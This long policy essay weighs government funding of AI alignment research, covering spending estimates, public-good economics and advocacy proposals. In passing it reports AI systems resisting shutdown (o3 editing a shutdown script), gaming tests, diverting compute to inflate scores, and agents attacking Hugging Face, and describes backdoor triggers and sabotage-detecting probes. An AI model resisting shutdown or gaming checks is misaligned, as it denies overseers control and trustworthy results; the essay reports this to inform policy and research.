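# Lobbying governments to fund AI alignment research: the options and their likely effects

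## What direct public funding means and who pays for alignment research now

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, without harmful behaviour of their own. Private money appears to pay for most of it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, employ their own research teams, and a few philanthropic foundations support non-profit laboratories, academics and independent researchers. Some researchers and advocates think governments should spend much more on this research than they do now. Whether that would be a good use of public money, and of the effort needed to win it, depends first on what the money would buy and how much others already spend.

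### What counts as alignment research

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, gives grants to outside researchers. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project must address one of two problems: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. Researchers call work on the first problem "AI control". Alignment research in the broad sense includes both AI control and interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs.

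A study of activation monitoring would fit AISI's question about control. Activations are the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network as it handles a request. The research team might record a model's activations while it carries out many tasks, some properly and some with planted sabotage. It would then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart, and test it on tasks and kinds of sabotage it had not been trained on. If the probe still caught the bad runs, a developer could use it as an alarm on a working system. Failure would be evidence against relying on such alarms. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed studies of probes as one of 21 research areas on which the foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months. In another area on the list, researchers test how well present methods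 produce systems that behave by planting a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model, applying the standard safety training, and checking whether the behaviour survives.

Testing a finished model is different from alignment research, though the same institutes may do both. Testers measure what a model can do or how often it misbehaves, and report the result to the developer or a government without changing the model. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (formerly CAISI), does this kind of testing. Alignment researchers look for methods to change a model or contain it. The two activities overlap, because nobody can show that a new method works without testing it, and Open Philanthropy also invited proposals for evaluations of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.

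Using AI in science is further from alignment research, although budget announcements can make the two look close. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission pays for AI in scientific research. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science* puts its first-year grants at $434 million, for projects such as faster calculations of how quarks and gluons behave and software to run particle accelerators. This is public spending on AI research, but these projects do nothing to make AI systems follow their users' intentions more reliably.

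### What counts as direct funding

Direct funding is public money, or publicly provided computing, that goes to specific research through grants, contracts, prizes or government laboratories. Officials or expert panels choose the research, and the cost appears in the public accounts. A tax credit instead lowers the tax bill of a company that spends on alignment. The company chooses the research, and may claim the credit for work it had planned anyway. Governments can also legally require companies to do or finance safety research, which keeps the cost out of the public accounts. Ordinary regulation limits what companies may build or release, and does not necessarily fund any research.

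Advocates do not always distinguish between these. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) proposed an international fund with government backing and left open whether governments should finance projects themselves or give AI companies tax credits. Philip Fox, who works on AI policy at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, wanted to get more alignment research done by any politically easy route, so the choice mattered little for his purpose. It matters to legislators because it determines who decides what the money is for.

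In the United States, an authorisation is a law that permits a programme and may cap its spending. The money comes from a separate law, an appropriation, and Congress can authorise a programme without ever funding it.

Lobbying, in the broad sense, is any organised attempt to influence such decisions. It includes meeting with legislators, ministers and their staff, drafting bill text, testifying, making submissions to consultations and spending reviews, and running campaigns that get constituents to write in. Registration and charity laws define lobbying more narrowly, and their definitions vary by country.

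### The 2025 estimate of under $400 million

Fox also estimated that companies, governments, universities and charities worldwide most likely spent less than $400 million a year on alignment, under 0.0004% of global GDP. He took $176 million from Stephen McAleese as the most that philanthropies, industry and academia spent. He then added $100 million for the world's AI safety institutes, making $276 million, and allowed another $124 million as a margin for error. He calculated that $400 million was 0.3% of the $131.5 billion that venture capital put into AI start-ups in 2024.

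Fox called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and noted that nobody had studied the question rigorously. The figures he added together are less certain than the total suggests. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2025) bases its figure for industry on guesses about the size of safety teams, not on company accounts. McAleese guessed 5 to 20 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind, 10 to 40 at Anthropic, and 5 to 15 at a start-up called Conjecture. He multiplied these numbers by a typical salary and roughly doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. That gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low, because companies such as OpenAI are likely to spend far more on computing than the non-profits he took his multiplier from. He also put Anthropic's whole staff at 164, which looks like a headcount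 from 2023.

McAleese's figure for universities depends almost entirely on which academic work is counted. He arrived at $220,000 a year when he counted only academics close to the effective altruism movement, the charitable network that provided much of the field's early money, and $64 million when he counted related academic work more generously. His best guess was about $1 million, before a one-off programme at the US National Science Foundation.

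The philanthropic figure has since turned out to be low as well. In the comments on his post, McAleese counted $63.6 million in 2024 grants from Open Philanthropy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, reports $168 million in commitments for the same year in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The higher figure also includes security and "fieldbuilding" (training, events and career support), and some of the commitments may not have been paid yet. But using it in Fox's sum cuts his $124 million margin by $104 million, to $20 million. If company spending was also at the top of McAleese's range, the total passes $400 million.

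Fox's estimate also overstates one part, because it counts the full $100 million for safety institutes as alignment research. The institutes spend much of their money on testing models, and Fox gave no breakdown. His estimate was a reasonable order of magnitude for 2024, but not a firm ceiling. It is now about two years out of date, and the field's largest funder has since multiplied its giving.

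### Philanthropic money in 2026

The best current figures by funder are in the 1 November edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants. The sums are in millions of US dollars, and many are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The foundation's own statement |
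| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; no published list of AI safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit, covering other causes as well |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target; over 60 in hand by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Results of its main grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Forecast for its first grant round |
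| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Mixed |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund warns of some double counting, because funders give to one another, but does not expect it to change the broad picture. Even the better-documented figures depend on what is counted. The bulletin lists $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, based on the grants listed under two of its funds, while Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The bulletin projects $40 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, while Manifund's separate grants database, Trace, estimates $25 million. Manifund says that AI assigned most of Trace's cause labels and that the database's totals for funders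 who do not report are best guesses.

Nobody has worked out how much of the $1.85 billion goes to alignment research. The funders in the table also pay for policy work, career grants, research on the welfare of AI systems, and defences against AI-assisted biological attack. A minimum is easier to establish. In a post, Coefficient Giving lists three large recent grants that are plainly for research or for bringing in researchers: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment laboratory led by Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which works on control; and $10 million towards an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety. Together they come to at least $240 million, some of it for spending after 2026. One foundation has therefore committed well over half of Fox's annual figure for the whole world to three recipients. The post also lists $68 million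 over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, but a strict count of alignment research would exclude that work.

More than half of the expected total comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In July, an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new funders. A few have arrived since, including the German technology investor Jan Beckers, who in September committed €50 million over three to seven years.

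### Governments and companies

The government share is harder to add up. AISI's main grant programme, the Alignment Project, is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. Manifund found no published figure for what each backer put in, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the fund is British public money. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which is offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and related subjects.

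The largest recent public commitment came in September 2026, when Canada and Germany promised money to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build an AI system with no goals of its own, which could act as a check on other systems. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported the C$300 million as secured, but LawZero (2026) more cautiously wrote "up to" in its press release. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* divides the sum into C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. Part of the money will buy computing infrastructure, and none of these accounts gives a yearly schedule, so the full sum cannot be counted as 2026 spending. The whole commitment is still smaller than the Genesis Mission's $434 million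 in science grants, which cover one year and come from one American department.

Most frontier developers do not disclose what they spend on safety. Their grants to outsiders are public and mostly small. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for the company's own model-training service. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of just over $10 million in 2023 that now appears to be winding down. In October, Nvidia pledged far more to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, but in computing "valued at $250 million" over five years rather than in cash.

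AI companies probably spend much more on alignment internally than they give in outside grants, but disclosure alone would not settle how much, because much of what makes a model safer also makes it a better product. McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and counts it as a contribution to safety. Companies also use it to help turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Counting all such training as alignment research would give a far higher figure than counting only the staff of a safety team, and either choice is defensible.

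### Set against investment in AI

The same difficulty affects any comparison with investment in AI as a whole. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new independent research laboratories that raised $23 billion over two years, or $11.5 billion a year on average. The philanthropic total for 2026, $1.85 billion, is about a sixth of that yearly average. This comparison makes the philanthropic total look large, because these "neolabs" are a small part of the industry. The count leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and fewer than 35% of the laboratories in it had released a commercial product. Fox used a broader measure, venture funding for AI start-ups. If that funding has stayed at its 2024 level, which is a cautious assumption, $1.85 billion would be about 1.4% of it. That is more than four times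 the share Fox calculated, though it covers only philanthropy and uses a wider definition than his.

The answer depends heavily on how one of the neolabs, Safe Superintelligence, is classified. The former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded the company in 2024, and it describes a safe superintelligence as its only product. Singh reports that it has raised $8 billion, $5 billion of it from Nvidia. The total is more than four times what all the philanthropies in the table together expect to give in 2026, but it counts as alignment funding only if the company's work is classed as safety research rather than capabilities research, meaning work to make AI systems able to do more.

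## The case that alignment is a neglected public good

There is a general economic reason to expect AI companies to spend less on alignment research than would be best for society. A company pays the full cost of its research but gets only part of the benefit, because rivals learn from the results and people who never bought the product are made safer by them. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and if it is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid. Much of what researchers learn about aligning AI systems fits that definition, and advocates of public funding conclude that governments should pay for the research that companies leave undone.

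### Why firms underfund research

The argument is much older than the AI industry. In a 1959 paper, "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", the economist Richard Nelson compared what research is worth to society with what it is worth to whoever pays for it. A profit-seeking company adds to its research budget until the last dollar brings it only a dollar back. If each dollar also benefits others, society would gain from more research than the company funds.

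Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, attributed the shortfall to three properties of research. It is risky, because nobody can predict what the money will produce, and full insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Its results are hard to own. Knowledge also costs the same to produce whether one factory uses it or a thousand, so any price above the cost of passing it on excludes people who could have used it.

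Patents only partly solve the ownership problem. Arrow pointed out that any productive use of information reveals some of it, and that employees take what they know to their next job. He imagined a company that runs tests and discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. A second inventor who then examines chemically related metals is building on that discovery, but no workable patent law could determine how much he owes the company for it. Information is also hard to sell privately, because a buyer can't judge its value until he has seen it, and then he no longer needs to pay for it. Arrow expected basic research to suffer most, since its results are useful only for further research. He concluded that the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, would have to finance it.

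He also saw a problem in the opposite case, where a company does manage to keep its results to itself and others who could have used them go without. This may be the more serious problem for alignment, because a developer that finds a good way to monitor its models and keeps it secret makes only its own systems safer.

### What spills over and what a developer keeps

Suppose a developer shows that probes on a model's activations reliably catch sabotage. Rivals can read a published paper or hire someone from the team to learn the most valuable part of this work, which is that the method works, what kind of examples to train a probe on, and which variants failed. The developer keeps the probe, which works only on the model it was trained for, along with the software that runs it cheaply, the recordings from its users, and a head start of some months. Companies therefore have good reason to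 pay for tuning their next release, but less reason to pay for general methods, theory, or careful studies of what doesn't work.

In a hypothetical case, the research costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. The total benefit to them is $20 million, but a developer that paid for the research alone would lose $6 million, so none of them does. If the method also spared people outside the industry $30 million of expected harm, its value to society would rise to $50 million, but each developer's benefit would still be $4 million.

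*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) says that frontier developers' safety research has high upfront costs and spillovers. It adds that the companies share a reputation, so an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, could devastate the whole industry. Each developer therefore has an interest in its rivals' safety, and so a reason to publish what it finds, but may also be tempted to leave the expense to the others.

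Developers do pay for some research they won't own. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to AISI's Alignment Project and stated that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and beneficial. The grant suggests that a leading developer accepts the premise of the public-good argument. But the sum is small for such a company, and one voluntary gift is weak evidence about whether the industry as a whole pays enough.

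### Harm to outsiders

Companies underinvest in alignment research partly because of spillovers, as they do in research on batteries or steel. The gap is wider for alignment because a failure can also hurt people who have no dealings with the developer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies the standard economic reasoning that companies spend too little on preventing harm to non-customers because they bear only part of that harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the problem is worse when harm is spread over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace.

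*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) builds this into a model of the whole economy. A company gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which can use it for the work the owner wants or divert some of it to raising a score that the owner doesn't value, for example by passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Diversion reduces the owner's output, so the owner has a private reason to dislike it. But diversion across all companies also raises the probability, *q*, of a common loss after which everyone keeps only a fraction, *ρ*, of their income. On average, people keep 1 − *q*(1 − *ρ*) of their income. With a 5% chance of losing 40%, they keep 98%. Each company is too small to change *q* noticeably, so its owner ignores the effect of the company's own agents on *q* when investing. As an example of one firm's agents harming another firm, Pinter cites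 the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing.

Two of the model's results should make advocates cautious. First, if every company spends more on checking its agents but installs just as much AI capacity as before, human welfare need not improve, because wages rise and the agents' useful work becomes less profitable. A small coordinated shift of money from capacity to checking can improve welfare. Checking agents is not research, but the contrast suggests that extra safety money may do less good if investment in capabilities continues unchanged. Second, when Pinter asked several frontier AI models for plausible values to put into the equations, their central answers implied little diversion and little added danger from the common risk "for now". Guesses from language models are weak evidence, so the size of the externality remains unknown.

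Harm to outsiders is a reason for grants, but it is equally a reason to make developers pay for the damage or to rely on insurers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers have often financed safety work that no single firm would.

### The faults that customers would notice

The most obvious objection is that companies already want aligned products because their customers do. A model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. Even the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which predicts that competition will reduce spending on safety, says that damage to trust and reputation could counteract this over the long run. It also says that nobody has directly studied safety investment in the AI market.

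The reply holds for many faults, because customers notice when a coding assistant deletes the wrong files or a chatbot insults people. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes competing travel agencies whose chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings. This hurts the agencies' reputations, so they have reason to train the model further or pay its provider to do so. In Tsoy's mathematical model, competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

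The provider may still invest too little. It bargains with each agency over a fee and recovers only part of what its safety training is worth to the agencies. If better training would save them $10 million and the provider could recover half of that in fees, it would spend at most $5 million. Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors that become rarer with more training data, and leaves out catastrophic risks. So the market may underprovide even the kind of safety that customers are willing to pay for.

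Customers are much less likely to notice a fault that looks like success, such as a coding agent gaming a test so that it passes. A system that behaves well only when tested will look fine in any demonstration, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that tests of behaviour alone may fail for this reason as systems advance. Customers are also unlikely to notice a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, or sabotage so rare that it passes for an ordinary bug. Other faults may appear only in systems more capable than those on sale, so customers have no reason to pay for research on them now. Customers might also notice some faults but not mind them, as when an agent does the job they wanted by breaking into someone else's server.

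The developer may know as little about a product's faults as the customer does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that a company with wrong information about its own product will also invest less in safety than consumers would want. Managers' incentives add to the problem because, as Trout notes, they hold their posts for a few years and the worst accidents are rare. Commercial pressure therefore leads companies to work on much of the misbehaviour that is visible, frequent and immediate, and a government that funded more of this work would partly be paying for product development. The case for public money is stronger for research on hidden faults. Some of that research, such as interpretability and tests for concealed behaviour, would also let customers see faults they can't see now, which would give companies more commercial reason to fix them.

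### Why governments rather than someone else

Research in general also has large spillovers, and companies do most of it anyway. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, gives yearly American research spending as $463 billion by the private sector and $138 billion by the public sector. Companies can spend that much and still invest too little. According to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), on US government support for computing research, there are serious theoretical objections to subsidising research, but the evidence still favours the presumption that markets alone would underfund it.

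In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his old paper but called it simplistic to explain public support for university research merely as a response to market failure. Showing that companies do something badly does not show that another institution would do it well. He still thought universities and public laboratories had an advantage in basic research, because they are more used to publishing everything they find. He also argued that technologies advance fastest when many groups try competing ideas and can build on one another's results. If he was right, public money for alignment should go to a variety of teams that publish. Grants that produced a developer's trade secrets would fill the gap in spending without spreading the knowledge.

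Philanthropy also meets Arrow's condition that the funder be free from profit and loss, so advocates of government funding have to show that the $1.85 billion expected from philanthropy in 2026 is too little or too precarious. More than half of that money comes from a single foundation, which is better evidence that it is too precarious than that it is too little.

### The Global Alignment Fund

Fox proposed his Global Alignment Fund in March 2025 on political as much as economic grounds. He argued that the public was paying little attention to AI's dangers, so politicians had much to lose and little to gain from strict rules, and that companies were becoming harder to regulate as industries and armed forces came to depend on them. Governments could agree to fund research in the meantime. He expected a "wake-up moment", such as a serious accident or heavy job losses, within one to three years.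 After that, regulation may be easier to pass. This would weaken the argument for funding research because nothing else is possible, but the underfunding that Arrow described would remain.

Fox thought the fund would be cheap, because so little was going to alignment that even a modest increase would pay for promising unfunded work. He also thought it would be hard to make partisan if governments presented it as protection against cyberattacks on infrastructure, engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI. He cited a 2024 survey in which 75% of American adults preferred safe AI development to racing to build extremely powerful AI first. The survey is weak evidence of support for government spending on alignment, because respondents gave up nothing by answering, and Fox himself observed that people didn't care enough to put AI safety on the political agenda.

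Countries without frontier developers could join, perhaps in exchange for access to the models. Some have done something similar on a smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute lists Canadian and Australian government bodies among the Alignment Project's backers. But the public-good argument applies to states as well as companies. A small country that pays for alignment research gets only a small part of the benefit, and it would get most of that part if others paid instead, so it has a reason to wait. Model access would give it something in return for paying, but only the countries and companies that control the models can promise that access.

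Fox argues that the fund would be worthwhile even if alignment turned out to be unsolvable, because governments would learn this from the failure of a serious attempt. Bengio and colleagues likewise don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, and they think extreme government measures would become necessary if it can't. But a programme could also fail because of poor projects, too little time or too little access to models, so its failure would be hard to interpret. Researchers who want their grants renewed also have little reason to say that the task is hopeless. To learn from a failure that alignment is unsolvable, a government would have to ask in advance for tests that a method could clearly fail, and repeat them on more capable models.

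### What 1% would raise

Fox estimated that the fund would increase world spending on alignment almost tenfold. He published most of his inputs, but not the average share of GDP that the countries spend on research and development, so the calculation below assumes 3%.

| Input | Value | Resulting sum | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP of 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes | $60 trillion | $60 trillion | Fox |
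| Share of GDP spent on research and development | 3% | $1.8 trillion | Assumed; Fox gives a range of 0.65% (India) to 4.93% (South Korea) |
| Governments' share of that spending | 20% | $360 billion | Fox |
| Contribution to the fund | 1% | $3.6 billion a year | Fox |

The result is nine times Fox's baseline of $400 million, or ten times if existing spending continues alongside it. An average of 2% would give $2.4 billion, six times the baseline. A public share of 20% looks reasonable, at least for the United States, where the figures in the Effective Altruism Forum post imply 23%.

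A country with a GDP of $1 trillion would pay $60 million a year at these rates, which is modest for a national science budget. The United States has nearly half of the 11 countries' combined GDP, so without it the fund would raise a little under $2 billion. The multiple has also shrunk because the baseline is out of date. The full $3.6 billion is only about twice what philanthropies alone expected to give in 2026, although their total covers more than alignment. The whole sum would pay for extra research only if governments added it to their science budgets, as Fox intended, and it didn't crowd out other spending.

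### Demands for a third, and for parity with defence

In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They suggested that governments use grants, prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once somebody has developed it. They argued that safety problems needed dedicated work because training bigger models with more computing power wouldn't be enough to solve them, and they cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

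The one-third share would cover much more than alignment. The paper's research agenda includes interpretability and the oversight of capable systems, but also bias, the testing of dangerous capabilities, and defences against AI-assisted attacks. The publication figure shows that safety is a small part of the field, but not what share of the money it should get, and the paper gives no calculation to support a third. The effect would also depend on the budget. A third of a small national AI programme might pay for a few laboratories, while a third of a frontier developer's research budget would transform the field. A fixed share has one advantage over Fox's fund. If the overall budget stays the same, more money for safety means less for capabilities, which is closer to the shift that raises welfare in Pinter's model.

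Other advocates compare safety spending with military spending. An open letter appeals to governments' "belief-consistency." By the letter's logic, a government isn't acting on its beliefs if it thinks AI could be about as dangerous as its military enemies but spends a tiny fraction of its defence budget on AI safety.

This leaves out how far the money would reduce the threat. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. An extra $1 billion of alignment research would be worth its price if it cut the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.01 percentage points. The threat of an equally costly war might justify a much larger or smaller budget, depending on how much another $1 billion would reduce the risk. Defence budgets also pay for soldiers, ships and ammunition every year, and they serve purposes besides protection against the worst threats. Alignment research needs a limited number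 of capable people and a great deal of computing, and more money could achieve little long before its budget approached the size of a defence budget.

Still, a government that takes the danger seriously but spends almost nothing on alignment research should be able to explain why. It may believe that research would do little good or that regulation would do more, and either belief could be consistent with low spending. If it has no such reason, its low spending suggests that good projects lack funding, as Fox assumed.

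Arrow thought that spending on research should grow until another dollar did no more good there than elsewhere. He doubted that anyone could calculate this directly, and suggested that governments estimate future returns from past ones. Nobody has yet measured the returns on alignment research, so Fox's 1%, the demand for a third, and the comparison with defence are not based on such an estimate.

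## The case that alignment research serves national strength

Some advocates argue that governments should fund alignment research because a system that reliably does what people intend is a better system. They appeal to things legislators already want, such as AI that businesses will buy, that the public will trust and that an army can rely on under attack. Unlike the public-good argument, this one doesn't depend on harms that many legislators doubt will ever happen, so even a senator who thinks human extinction is science fiction could vote for the money.

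Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, has made this case repeatedly. His American company builds AI products for clients and also does alignment research. His article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, *How Trump can make AI safe*, called for an alignment programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and argued that unaligned AI would threaten American sovereignty as much as Chinese-built AI would. He conceded that nobody knows if or when AI will pose an existential threat. AE Studio could gain from such a programme. It advertises that three US defence and intelligence marketplaces have assessed its work as "awardable", a status that makes the company a candidate for contracts.

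### The negative alignment tax

AE Studio set out the argument most fully in an essay, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025). It argued that some alignment work improves the product, so the "alignment tax" can be negative. This tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Policymakers often assume that it is positive. If it is high, a company or country that aligns its systems will fall behind one that doesn't. AE Studio compared aligned AI to solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30, after decades of research and public support. Georgetown, Texas, a traditionally conservative city, switched to renewable electricity in 2015 because the price was lower and steadier.

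Solar power was expensive for decades before it became cheap. Comparing alignment research to it supports public spending on alignment methods that aren't yet profitable, but doesn't show that any of them already are.

AE Studio cited reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, as an example of a method that already has economic value. It said the leading developers adopted this safety technique mainly because it made models more useful. In *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, Rosenblatt (2025) compared a model without RLHF to a genius who ignores requests. He credited the method with increasing the value of AI by "trillions of dollars". He gave no calculation, and he attributed the whole increase to RLHF, although larger models and more computing also contributed.

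RLHF shows that a method from safety research can sell, but it is less clear how much alignment it provides. AE Studio says on its own website that RLHF and similar methods shape a model's behaviour without aligning "the model underneath". RLHF may also fail as AI systems become smarter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, argues in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* that the method relies on people's ability to supervise a system, and that they won't be able to supervise one much smarter than themselves. RLHF, the best example of a negative alignment tax, may therefore address only the easier part of the alignment problem.

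### What two of the cited studies measured

To show a negative alignment tax, researchers would have to compare two versions of a model that cost the same to develop, one with the alignment method and one without. The aligned version would have to do better both on ordinary tasks and on a test of alignment, such as how often it sabotages work when nobody seems to be checking. AE Studio listed ten studies as examples of alignment that brings a competitive advantage, but judging by its summaries, few come close to this standard.

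One of the ten, "Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" by Lin and colleagues (2023), did measure both performance and alignment, at least in RLHF's sense. RLHF can make a model forget some of what it learned earlier. The researchers averaged the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from before and after RLHF. According to AE Studio, this balanced alignment and the original abilities better than more complex remedies did, with "minimal loss" of earlier knowledge. Even a minimal loss leaves some alignment tax. If RLHF cut a model's test score from 80 to 74 and averaging brought it back to 79, for example, the tax would fall from six points to one.

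Another, "Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking" by Lee and colleagues (2025), measured ordinary performance. The model generates several solutions to a planning problem, then recombines and refines them until it has used a fixed amount of computing. It solved many more of the complex planning tasks than it did with a single attempt, or with simpler kinds of repetition that used the same amount of computing. The score depends on whether the plan works, so a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour could do equally well. AE Studio described the technique as "aligning the inference process itself". If producing more correct answers counts as alignment, the alignment tax is negative by definition and the claim has no bearing on safety.

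Three of the other studies reported better accuracy in mathematics, and one reported fewer factual errors in answers based on retrieved documents. Two come closer to the standard because they reported gains in both harmlessness and helpfulness. None of AE Studio's ten summaries describes a test of whether a model would conceal bad behaviour. The list refutes the belief that safety work always makes a product worse, but it doesn't support AE Studio's broader conclusion that alignment is, on balance, "not a cost".

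### AE Studio's three proposals

AE Studio first proposed that governments give computing credits, grants or preference in contracts to companies that adopt the best alignment methods or openly document their tests of new ones. Companies that did neither would face no penalty. Much of this support would go towards using known methods, but a company doesn't need a grant to adopt a method that already improves its product. The incentive would achieve more if officials reserved it for methods that aren't yet profitable, though they would then have to identify capabilities work that had been labelled as safety research.

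The second proposal was to have large numbers of AI agents do alignment research. AE Studio thought this would be worthwhile even if only about 1% of the results were remotely useful. But someone has to find the useful ones, and if an expert needed an hour to check each result, checking 1,000 results would take 1,000 hours and yield ten useful ones, or 100 hours for each. The proposal therefore depends on checking results quickly as much as on having cheap agents.

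Finally, AE Studio suggested that computing centres on federal land, or with federal funding, reserve an unspecified percentage of their capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research. This could help academics who can't afford to rent computing power, but the "capability-friendly" condition would exclude any project that made systems safer without making them more capable.

### The defence argument

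By December 2025 Rosenblatt was asking for research money more directly. Rosenblatt and Cameron Berg, a research director at AE Studio, observed in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* (2025) that the Pentagon was negotiating contracts worth up to $200 million each with AI companies, without investing comparably in making the systems steerable and secure. They wanted the government itself to fund neglected alignment research, as it had funded cryptography. Major Pentagon contracts, they proposed, should also require companies to devote computing power to interpretability, reliable shutdown, stable long-term objectives and the removal of "sleeper agents", meaning hidden triggers for bad behaviour. They also repeated the idea of research zones on federal land with alignment requirements.

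Armed forces have a particular reason to want alignment research, because an enemy will look for faults in their systems. An online shop may never notice a fault that occurs once in a million requests, but an enemy who knows what triggers such a fault in a military system can cause it whenever it is useful. Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, also connects reliability with military strength. He approved of the Pentagon's emphasis on speed but argued that its procedures for assuring that AI works would have to catch up. The Pentagon could improve those procedures by testing finished systems more, however, without funding research into new alignment methods.

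Rosenblatt's June op-ed cited an experiment as evidence that the danger had already arrived. Palisade Research, a non-profit laboratory, gave OpenAI's o3 model a script that would shut it down. In 79 of 100 trials, o3 edited the script so that the shutdown would fail. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still disobeyed 7% of the time. The drop suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the problem, and those are easier to correct than a drive for self-preservation. Even so, few commanders would accept a system that resisted shutdown 7% of the time.

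Some defence analysts think warnings of this kind go too far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* criticises claims about military AI that are based on tests unlike responsible use, including studies of off-the-shelf models not adapted for the task. This is a fair objection to treating an experiment as a forecast, but it applies less to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, whose victim was a real company.

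The evidence that China is ahead in alignment is weak. In June 2025 Rosenblatt described an $8.2 billion Chinese fund as dedicated to "centralized AI control research". In December Rosenblatt and Berg gave the same sum and launch month for what they called the National AI Industry Investment Fund, and investing in the AI industry is different from investing in alignment. Without the fund, their case rests mainly on official Chinese statements that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable", which express an aim but aren't evidence of spending.

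### Assurance research and the AI Action Plan

A memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, has more to offer on institutions and budgets. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, wrote of "assurance and security" instead of alignment, although the memo came out of a fellowship in AI safety policy. It covers three kinds of research:

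- how models acquire unexpected abilities, and how to test for these and for deception;
- how to protect models and the hardware they run on from theft and tampering;
- how to prevent groups of AI agents from coordinating in secret or spreading one another's failures.

Much of the work on deception and on groups of agents would count as alignment research. Protecting hardware mainly defends a model against people.

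Kraprayoon proposed that DARPA and the National Science Foundation lead a consortium with companies and universities. Companies would provide computing credits and access to their models, and in return government-funded researchers would work on problems the companies face. A fellowship would support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and recruit other researchers for fixed terms to run a fast-grant programme. It would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants. Agencies could start under existing law with a pilot of $5 million to $10 million, and could move 5–10% of their AI research funds to security and assurance. That would start work sooner than a new appropriation, but would take money from other AI research.

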